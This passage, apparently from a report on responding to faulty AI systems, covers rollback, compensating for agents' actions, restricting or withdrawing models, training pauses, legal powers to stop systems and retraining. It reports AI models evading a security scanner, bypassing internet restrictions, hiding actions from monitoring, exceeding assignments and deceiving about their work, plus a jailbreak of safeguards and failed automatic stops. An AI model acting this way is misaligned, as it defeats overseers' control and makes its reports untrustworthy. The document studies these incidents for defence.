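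The protests don't prove that GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it, since OpenAI had seen only months earlier that users' approval can reward flattery. Whether or not the attachment was healthy, OpenAI could have reduced the harm by giving people time to adjust, as it did when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the date 15 days ahead, said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and pointed to new controls for warmth and tone in its successors. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but two weeks seems short for someone who has to rebuild a workflow, although users had known since August that the model might not stay.

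An operator cannot give users two weeks' notice before rolling back a dangerous version, but it can still tell them immediately what has changed and let them export work that depends on the newer version.

### Undoing what agents have done

Suppose the insurer's chatbot can also change customer records and make payments. If a faulty version runs for a week before the insurer restores the old one, the wrong records and payments remain. *Mnemosyne* (2026), which describes a system for repairing AI-generated workflows, explains that restoring a checkpoint resets a system's own state without reversing its effects on the outside world. The operator needs to offset each of those effects with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment.

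*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. The table adds an example of each for the insurer.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a claim | Act freely |
| Restorable | Editing an internal note after saving a copy | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | Charging a customer, who can get a refund | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
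| Hard to recover | Changing who can access an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Emailing medical records to a stranger | Never act alone |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, writing it back is permitted, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed version. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. The labels are drafts and may overstate reversibility. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI help, 75 ratings matched, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class.

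Even a successful rollback can erase changes that other people made after the agent acted. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited it too, and restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. Software that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the other person's if the two were in separate paragraphs. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to sort out. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check against that state would not have detected the loss.

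#### A tested system for compensation

Compensating actions come from database engineering. In a design called a saga, each step of a long transaction has a matching step that offsets it, and if something fails, the software runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built such a system for AI agents. It logs every tool the agent uses. If a tool fails, the system retries if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it works backwards through the log, compensating each completed step. To cancel a flight, for example, it finds the cancellation tool and passes it the confirmation number from the original booking. Developers can specify these pairs of tools in advance, or the system can use a language model to find them.

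Perera and colleagues tested RAC on simulated customer service tasks. An agent succeeded if it completed the task or declined it without leaving unwanted effects. On airline tasks, the same kind of agent succeeded 82% of the time without RAC and 97% with it. On telecom tasks, RAC raised the success rate from 45% to 99%, and the agent completed nearly all the tasks instead of declining most of them. This took more than three times as much text processing.

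In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, with the third booking certain to fail, and then cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, and the ordinary agent never did. But RAC failed all three runs when the stronger GPT-5.4 replaced the small Gemini model used until then. Three runs are too few to establish that the stronger model is worse at this, but the failures show that RAC does not guarantee a clean reversal, even when the task requires only two simple cancellations.

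RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if RAC cannot find a way to compensate for them. This avoids an error when the agent does something harmless that has no reverse action, such as displaying text. But RAC treats an email to the wrong customer the same way, so the insurer could believe a rollback was complete when it was not. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a better rule, which is to classify actions beforehand and require explicit authorisation for those that nobody can compensate for.

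The compensating action can go wrong too. Suppose the insurer's agent sends a refund and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the customer may get the money twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such lost confirmations. The agents, mostly running on small open models, completed 84% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered in only 47% of those cases when a confirmation was lost. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. A reliable remedy is to give each request a unique key so that the receiving server can recognise a repeat. In the three tasks where the server supported such keys, the agents that used them always recovered and never duplicated an effect.

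Compensation is weaker than a true reversal even when it works. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), a paper on cloud software, points out that others can see the original effect until the compensation arrives. If the insurer wrongly takes money from a customer on Monday and refunds it on Thursday, the customer may miss a rent payment on Tuesday.

Most compensation systems respond when a tool fails, but a faulty version of a chatbot may make hundreds of wrong payments without an error message. The insurer will need to find these payments later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that someone who discovers a bad record can find everything that followed from it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any rollback mechanism. The insurer could start by storing the chatbot's version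 number with each payment.

### When the old version is worse in another way

An earlier version can lack the new fault and still be the worse choice. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. Rolling back to the 7 October version would reduce the errors but bring back the flattery. Rolling back to the August model would increase the errors, since it made more than either October version. OpenAI published no comparison of how much each version flatters users, so outsiders can't tell whether the reduction in flattery justified the additional errors.

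Security flaws make this choice harder. Suppose the insurer discovered in March that a certain message made its chatbot reveal other customers' claims, repaired the flaw in April, and released an update in June that made the answers worse. Restoring the March version would improve the answers but reopen the leak. If the poor answers cost 30 units a week and the leak has a 1% chance each week of causing a loss of 2,000, its expected cost is 20 a week, so the rollback is slightly better. But attackers may have learned about the flaw when the insurer repaired it. If this triples the chance of an attack, the expected cost rises to 60 a week, and the insurer should keep the June version while it looks for another solution.

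An operator can often restore an old model and keep the current safeguards. Anthropic, for example, could restore an earlier version of Fable 5 and keep the classifier it later trained against the technique that Amazon's researchers found. Nobody has run that combination before, so the operator has to test it like any other new version.

Sometimes every available version has the same serious flaw. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a leaked model that helps attackers get around another company's filters. If that company's older models use the same filters, rolling back to them doesn't fix the problem. For such cases, O'Brien and colleagues list withdrawing earlier versions as one of a developer's options, though this may leave users without a replacement.

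## Restricting, pausing and withdrawing a system, and who may order it

If every available version of a system has the same flaw, a rollback won't remove it. The operator can then limit who uses the system and for what, pause it, or end access. The operator doesn't need to understand the flaw first, and most of these steps are easy to reverse. But users lose some or all of the system's benefits in the meantime, and a company that earns money from a system may wait too long to stop it. Regulators and courts can sometimes force the company to act, though their powers over AI are new and patchy.

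### Five kinds of restriction

Most restrictions in use today fit a list that O'Brien and colleagues drew up in 2023 for models that customers access through a developer's servers. The table shows how the list applies to the insurer's chatbot.

| Restriction | What it limits | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Who has access | Only existing policyholders can use it |
| Frequency | How much people can use it in a given time | Each customer can send 20 messages an hour |
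| Capabilities or features | What the system can do | It can no longer make payments |
| Use cases | What people may use it for | It answers questions about cars but not about health insurance |
| Shutdown | Whether it runs at all | Human staff answer every question |

Shutdown covers a wide range, from taking a model off the market to destroying it, and only the first is reversible.

O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to combine these measures. In one of their scenarios, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send each hour. This makes it practical to build agents on the model, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the attackers and improving its tracking.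 Such a limit severely hampers a large automated campaign but barely affects someone who asks ten questions a day.

Developers now also use some finer restrictions. When Anthropic's classifiers send a suspicious request to a weaker model, the user loses a capability but keeps the service. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

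The bigger change since 2023 is that developers also restrict models that no customer has used. In July 2026, OpenAI paused its own employees' access to a new model built to work for long periods. The model had deliberately evaded a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI then rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions. After the Hugging Face incident the same month, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided job by job what could safely resume.

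### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous systems, writes that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Perez also cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

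An order to exclude some users therefore became a complete withdrawal, because the company could not tell which users the order covered. An operator can exclude a group only if it has already collected the information that identifies its members. Asking every user for a passport would have been a heavy burden to impose in case of an order that few people expected, but a company that sells a model with unusual hacking abilities could at least verify its business customers.

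#### The disputed evidence

The government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Perez, it has published neither the directive nor any specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Its later tests supported the claim about other models, since all eight it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and either could have contradicted it.

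The evidence gives even less reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Trusted partners had access to that model with fewer safeguards from the start, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed nothing new about what those partners could do. The government may have had other reasons, such as keeping strong hacking tools away from foreign intelligence services, but it gave none that outsiders could assess.

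Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and considered both extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If Anthropic describes CAISI's view correctly, the department's own specialists did not share the apparent concern about the old safeguards, at least by the end of June.

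#### The staged return

To return the models to service, Anthropic trained its new classifier against the reported technique. This training also caused more false positives for programmers. The success rate of over 99% applies only to that technique, so it is weak evidence about other ways around the safeguards.

Access then returned in steps. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the export controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services, 19 days after the withdrawal. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited somewhat longer. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, probably because its few users were easy to identify.

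Anthropic drew one practical conclusion, which was that developers and governments need a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a scale with four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
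- how easily others can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. If such a scale had existed in June, the government and the company could at least have argued about particular scores. But the companies drafting the scale sell AI models or access to them, so a regulator that adopts it should do its own scoring.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI stopped its own work in September 2026 without an order from anyone. It had also paused that summer, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes as the first time the company had halted parts of its development over safety concerns. Under OpenAI's rule for future emergencies, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. If the alert has the highest priority, the responsible teams must pause the activity unless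 they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run should therefore last about an hour after the system first detects it.

These precautions are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. Experts told Forlini's magazine that investigating the Hugging Face incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million in computing alone.

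#### The run that did not stop

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot while trying to solve a search task. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI calling this "a lot less severe" than some earlier incidents. But OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the incident showed that it could.

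Monitoring produced an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped at all. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. The August rule would have allowed 30 minutes for an alert of the highest priority.

An automatic stop that fails in this way can be worse than none. A reviewer who expects dangerous runs to stop automatically may conclude that a run is safe because it hasn't stopped. Without an automatic stop, the reviewer would at least know that they had to decide whether to stop the run.

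#### Conditions for resuming

After ending the run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Before resuming, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap, and they had to red-team the system further. OpenAI also decided never to resume training that model, although its reward signal had already penalised the behaviour. This seems wise, since the penalty had not prevented the behaviour.

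Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. By then OpenAI had added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It had also set teams of AI agents to attack its research environment. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected to the outside for purposes such as logging and authentication. If OpenAI had repaired only the known gap and restarted the next day, most of these weaknesses would probably have remained.

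OpenAI's frontier models now train with a stored copy of the web instead of live internet access. OpenAI will restore access when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not explain what those improvements would be. Because the condition is so vague, OpenAI can choose the standard after it has seen the evidence.

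The two conditions in September were more specific, but neither mentioned the failed automatic stop. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

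#### New rules for stopping

In late September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines for future training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They propose that developers complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese account of the guidelines, describes the review. A colleague from outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all related runs takes effect.

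Because a single veto can stop a run, stopping is easier than continuing. This is appropriate when a needless pause costs money and a wrong continuation could harm people outside the company. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply once employees or customers are using a model.

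The guidelines also call for an automatic pause when nobody responds to a priority alert in time. That rule might not have helped on 20 September, because a reviewer did respond. A safer rule would stop the run after 30 minutes unless someone has confirmed a false alarm, even if a reviewer has acknowledged the alert.

By November, OpenAI had gone some way towards this. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. The faster halt would have saved almost no time in September, because staff lost the two and a half hours before anyone gave an instruction. An unannounced drill that measured the time from the first alert to the end of the run would be a better test.

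### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often people stop AI systems that do harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 incidents, following a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance. Perez retained 1,213 incidents and found no stop in roughly 80% of them.

The models also coded whether a stop had been possible and, when one was possible but nobody made it, what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. Switching the system off was technically possible, but nobody had the authority or duty to do it. For physical harms and AI agents, the missing element was mostly technical, so even someone with full authority had no adequate way to halt the system. A law that only requires developers to build an off switch would therefore do little about harms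 such as false medical advice from a chatbot.

The 80% figure needs some caution. Agreement between the two language models shows that the protocol gives consistent answers, but the models learned from much of the same text and could both be wrong. The judgement that a stop was possible is the most doubtful part, since the coder has to imagine what someone could have done with a system known only from a written account.

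Accounts of an incident may describe the harm but leave out how the incident ended. If the accounts omit a third of all stops, the true share of incidents in which people stopped the system would be 30% rather than 20%. A system that someone stops early may also do no harm and never enter the data. The study therefore can't show that people fail to stop four out of five dangerous systems. The incidents excluded from the original 1,400 matter less, because even if people had stopped the system in every one of them, about 70% of the 1,400 would still have had no stop.

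#### When everyone can press the button

Sometimes no one stops a system promptly even though people have the authority and a working switch. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Giving everyone the ability to stop a system does not make any particular person responsible for stopping it. OpenAI's reviewers had a milder version of this problem in September.

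An escalator is the easiest case, because one button stops the whole machine. Perez contrasts it with a chemical plant, where operators must shut down the parts in the right order, and a railway, where stopping one train affects the others. AI agents are harder still to stop, since several organisations may each control part of the system, and a capable agent might resist.

If staff need to stop the insurer's chatbot and it can make payments, ending its conversations will not cancel the payments it has already scheduled. Staff also have to revoke its passwords, clear its task queue, and ask the bank to hold recent transfers. They should save the logs before anyone restarts a server, and tell customers with unfinished claims where to go.

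In the Hugging Face incident, the platform's security staff stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. They could protect Hugging Face's systems but had no control over the agents responsible. OpenAI could control the agents, but it did not know it needed to intervene until it traced the intrusion to them four days later.

### Who can stop what

| Who | What they can stop | Main limit |
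|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training runs, and access to models on its own servers | It cannot stop copies of a model that others have downloaded |
| Deploying organisation | Its own use of the system | It cannot withdraw the model from anyone else |
| Regulator | Whatever a law lets it order, which may include a recall | It usually needs the company to carry out the order |
| Court | The conduct of the parties before it, through an injunction | It can act only when someone brings a case |

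The developer has the most direct control, but also some strong reasons not to use it. O'Brien and colleagues list damage to its reputation, lost income, legal risks and the possibility of falling behind less careful competitors. They suggest that developers include in their contracts a right to restrict a model, so that customers expect restrictions and cannot easily claim damages.

The organisation that deploys a system can often act fastest. An insurer, for example, needs nobody's permission to switch off its chatbot and send customers to human staff. But if the fault is in the underlying model, other companies will continue to use it, so the insurer should tell the developer.

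Courts are slower but can bind both companies and governments. In the United States, someone who wants a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is still open, must generally show that they are likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. A customer who lost money because of an insurer's chatbot would find it difficult to show irreparable harm, because the insurer could repay the money. Courts can also suspend or overturn a regulator's order, which makes them the main protection against a needless one.

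#### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets out the most detailed powers. Its terms differ slightly from ordinary usage. Withdrawal means preventing further supply of a system, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have.

| Article | Who acts | What the article provides |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state |
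| 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate |
| 79 | National authorities | An authority can investigate a system that presents a risk and, if it breaks the rules, order correction, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days |
| 93 | European Commission | The Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

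Article 26 requires deploying organisations to suspend use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider and the authority, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk.

These powers have different start dates. Articles 79 and 93 have applied since 2 August 2026. Measures under Article 93 are worded as requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The start date for Articles 14, 20 and 26 depends on the kind of system. For AI in products that already need outside approval, such as much medical software, the Act as passed in 2024 sets it at August 2027. For other high-risk uses, such as hiring, the original date was August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. Authorities may therefore not yet be able to enforce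 these three articles.

This timetable also weakens Article 79. An authority can already order a recall, but for high-risk systems it would mainly be enforcing requirements whose start dates are in the future or uncertain. The EU's older medical device law better protects a hospital with a faulty diagnostic tool, because it already requires manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall unsafe products.

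The Act also has gaps in coverage. The insurer's claims chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, although a system that sets prices for health insurance is. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could have trouble using Article 93 against a training run like the one in September, even if the model had attacked someone during training.

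Perez objects that Article 14 leaves the difficult questions open, including who may stop a system, when, and what counts as a safe state. Suppose a hospital's tool sorts 40 scans a day by urgency. If staff switch it off and the scans queue in order of arrival, a patient with a brain haemorrhage may wait for hours. A safe state would require a doctor to sort the scans by hand, and the hospital has to arrange this before it needs to switch the tool off.

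Other countries' laws have similar gaps, including South Korea's, which provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None of them fully explains how different organisations should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

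#### The United States

Congress has passed no law specifying who may stop an AI system. State AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, but according to Perez they give no one the power to halt a running system. A June 2026 executive order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This helps explain why the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. Later that month, the government relied on voluntary agreements when it asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and the company complied under protest.

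The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July 2026. Perez objects to the "kill switch" metaphor because it makes stopping a system look like an engineering problem. Even with a reliable switch, Congress would still have to decide what evidence justifies using it, how a company can contest an order, and who is responsible if a system is stopped too late or unnecessarily.

### Emergency orders and the evidence behind them

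A government deciding whether to withdraw a system before a full review has to weigh the harm the system could do in the meantime against the loss to users if the withdrawal proves needless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator hears of a flaw that has a 10% chance of being serious. A serious flaw would cause a loss of 50 a day, users would lose 2 a day from a needless withdrawal, and a proper review takes ten days. Leaving the system running during the review has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 × 10, or 50. Withdrawing it first has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 × 10, or 18, so the regulator should order the withdrawal before the review. If the chance of a serious flaw were only 2%, the expected loss would be 10 with the system running and 19.6 with it withdrawn, so it should stay available during the review.

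The loss in this calculation is only the harm that a withdrawal would prevent, so Anthropic's comparison with other models matters a great deal. If attackers can get the same exploit from eight other models, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents very little harm, even if the flaw is real. Running that comparison on one exploit should take days at most, so the government could have asked for it in the first week.

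Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The best objection to such transparency is that evidence about a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous. Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and an intelligence agency may be unable to reveal how it learned of a threat. These are reasons not to publish the evidence, but they don't justify withholding it from everyone. A judge could examine it in a closed hearing, or independent specialists could test the claim and publish only their conclusion.

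EU product safety law has a workable compromise. Before an authority restricts a product, the company normally gets at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases the authority can act at once, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision. It must also state the exact grounds. The AI Act applies the same procedure to orders under Article 79. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to explain its decision soon afterwards.

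An emergency order should expire after a few days unless the government renews it with evidence. The harm from a withdrawal grows every day, while people learn much of what they will ever learn about a reported flaw in the first week. Without an expiry date, the company has to persuade the government to end the order, and officials who lift it take the blame if something later goes wrong.

Perez would go further than the EU in some respects. Organisations would have to maintain every point at which someone can stop an agent, and authorities could order infrastructure providers, such as cloud companies, to interrupt one in an emergency. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to see the evidence needed to justify a stop. This right seems the most valuable of the proposals because it would have helped in both 2026 cases. An independent evaluator could have checked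 the government's claims about Fable 5 in June and OpenAI's repairs in September.

Giving an authority power over infrastructure is riskier. If an agent has copied itself to rented servers, the cloud provider may be the only one able to stop it. But the same servers may hold a hospital's records and process an insurer's payments, and a government could use the power against a company it dislikes. A law could limit the power to cases in which the developer cannot or will not stop the system, and require the authority to specify which accounts or machines an order covers.

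Whoever orders a stop should also state the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic had to work out with the government what would be enough, which turned out to be a classifier against one technique. OpenAI named its conditions within a week of the September incident, so outsiders could see that they did not cover the failed automatic stop.

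## Retraining

A pause doesn't change the model, so the fault returns when the system restarts unless someone has repaired it. Sometimes staff can repair it by changing the software around the model, but if the fault is in the model's parameters, the developer may have to retrain the model. Retraining is usually the slowest and most expensive of the five actions, though it can produce a better model than any the developer already has. Most of the evidence about the old model no longer applies to the new one.

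### Four kinds of retraining

Retraining on fresh data repeats the original training with more recent cases, which makes it a suitable response to drift. For example, a mortgage lender can take a model trained on borrowers from 2015 and retrain it on borrowers from 2018, keeping the same prediction target.

Fine-tuning to correct a fault uses a much smaller set of examples, often a few hundred or a few thousand, that show the right behaviour where the model goes wrong. The training algorithm adjusts the existing parameters until the model is more likely to give answers like those in the examples. If the insurer's chatbot keeps promising flood cover that a policy excludes, staff can write correct answers to a few hundred questions about flood cover.

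In further reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because this doesn't require examples of correct answers, it suits faults that are easier to recognise than to correct, such as an agent exceeding its instructions halfway through a six-hour task. The weak point is the grader. OpenAI added user ratings to GPT-4o's training as a reward of this kind, and suspected that they had helped make the model sycophantic.

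Developers may want a model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain records, perhaps because someone has a right to have them erased. Training from scratch without the records is reliable but takes a lot of computation. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) reduce the retraining needed by dividing the training data into separate parts, training one model on each, and combining the models' predictions. To erase a record, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it, which with 20 parts is about a twentieth of the work. But each model learns from less data, so accuracy can fall, and the design is poorly suited to a chatbot built on one very large model. Developers of such chatbots often fine-tune the model to suppress the unwanted knowledge instead.

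### From diagnosis to release

Suppose the insurer's staff find 300 conversations in which the chatbot wrongly promised flood cover. They should first check what information the software gave the chatbot. If it supplied last year's policy document, they only need to replace the document. They can also quickly test the model by pasting the relevant clause into the question. If the answers become correct, the model can interpret the clause, and the problem is how the software finds it. If the answers are still wrong, retraining may help.

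The training set should include claims under older policies that cover floods, as well as conversations from the 300 with corrected answers. In all 300, the right answer is that the policy excludes floods, so a chatbot trained only on them could learn to turn down every flood claim. Staff should keep about 100 of the 300 out of training, so that they can later test whether the chatbot has learned the rule or only the examples. They should also reward more than avoiding false promises, because otherwise a chatbot that tells everyone to phone the office would earn the full reward.

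Training starts from a saved checkpoint, and the developer saves more along the way because the last version may not be the best. A model trained only on flood questions tends to get worse at other work, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing examples of ordinary work into the training data reduces this.

Staff then test the new version on the flood questions they kept back, on cases that the old version handled well, and on the safety tests that the old version passed. The safety tests are needed even when the training data had nothing to do with safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on even ordinary, harmless examples could make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. One of the models was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

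If the new version passes, the insurer can release it in stages with the old version ready for a rollback.

### Better averages and new failures

A retrained model can score higher on average and still fail cases that the old one got right. Suppose the old chatbot answered 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 920. The new version may have corrected 50 old mistakes and made 30 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls these new mistakes negative flips. Two versions that both score 900 could differ on as many as 200 questions, if each fails 100 that the other answers correctly.

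This happens because the same parameters contribute to many different answers. An adjustment that makes the chatbot more careful about floods can also make it more hesitant about burst pipes. Training usually minimises the average error, so it will worsen answers to a rare kind of question if that produces a larger gain on a common one. If all 30 new mistakes concern boat insurance, the chatbot has become much worse for customers with boats.

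New mistakes can also do more harm than old ones. The insurer's staff may have learned to double-check the chatbot's answers about floods and to trust it on boats. If each new mistake does twice as much harm as an old one, 30 new mistakes outweigh the 50 corrections, and the insurer should keep the old version despite its lower score.

Comparing a chatbot's old and new versions question by question is better than comparing their averages, but a chatbot's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose both versions have a 90% chance of answering any given question correctly. One run of each on 1,000 questions would produce about 90 apparent negative flips, where the old version is right and the new one is wrong (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the new version is no worse. Staff should run each question several times before concluding that the new version has lost an ability.

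### When retraining pays

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, treat retraining as a trade-off between two costs. Over a given period, the total is

Total cost = α · (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in each step

The factor α is the cost of one retraining, measured in the same units as the errors. Suppose the insurer's fraud classifier handles 10,000 claims a month, each mistake costs €5, and retraining costs €6,000, including the tests. Then α is 6,000/(10,000 × 5), or 0.12. One retraining costs as much as a 12-percentage-point rise in the error rate for one month.

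If the error rate rises by one point each month after training, the extra mistakes cost nothing in the first month, €500 in the second, €1,000 in the third, and so on. With retraining every T months, the average monthly cost of retraining and extra mistakes is then 6,000/T + 250(T − 1) euros.

| Retraining interval | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Every month | €6,000 |
| Every 3 months | €2,500 |
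| Every 5 months | €2,200 |
| Every 12 months | €3,250 |

Retraining every five months is best here, but four or six months would be almost as good, since each would cost €2,250. Retraining every month to be safe would be by far the worst choice in the table.

Real models don't deteriorate so evenly. Regol and colleagues therefore forecast how well the current model and a retrained one would perform in future steps, estimate the uncertainty of each forecast, and use these estimates to decide whether to retrain. Their method can work from only a few past results, which is often all an operator has. On seven datasets, it consistently did better than the alternatives they tried. Drift detectors are at a disadvantage in such a comparison because they respond to a change in the data whether or not retraining is worth the money.

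The experiments covered classification, where each answer is right or wrong. The model also requires a value for the ratio α, which Regol and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to specify. A fraud department can estimate it, but an error by an AI agent that sometimes exceeds its authority could do almost any amount of harm. The calculation should also include the risk that retraining creates a new fault.

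### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than its predecessor to what OpenAI called laziness, which, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, included giving up when a task became hard. But iDNES.cz's *OpenAI na poslední chvíli zastavila Astru. Při testech překračovala zadání* reports that the more persistent model also carried on more often when it should have waited for the user. OpenAI's Saachi Jain described this as a balance between staying within the assignment and not giving up at the first obstacle.

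Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, says the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always disclose what it had done. It did worse on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal did not name them.

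A single reward could have caused both problems, though this is a guess. If a grader checks only whether a task is finished, an agent that never stops to ask permission will finish more tasks, and one that glosses over its failures may get credit for tasks it didn't finish. OpenAI was still planning research into the root causes when it cancelled the release, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

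#### The further training

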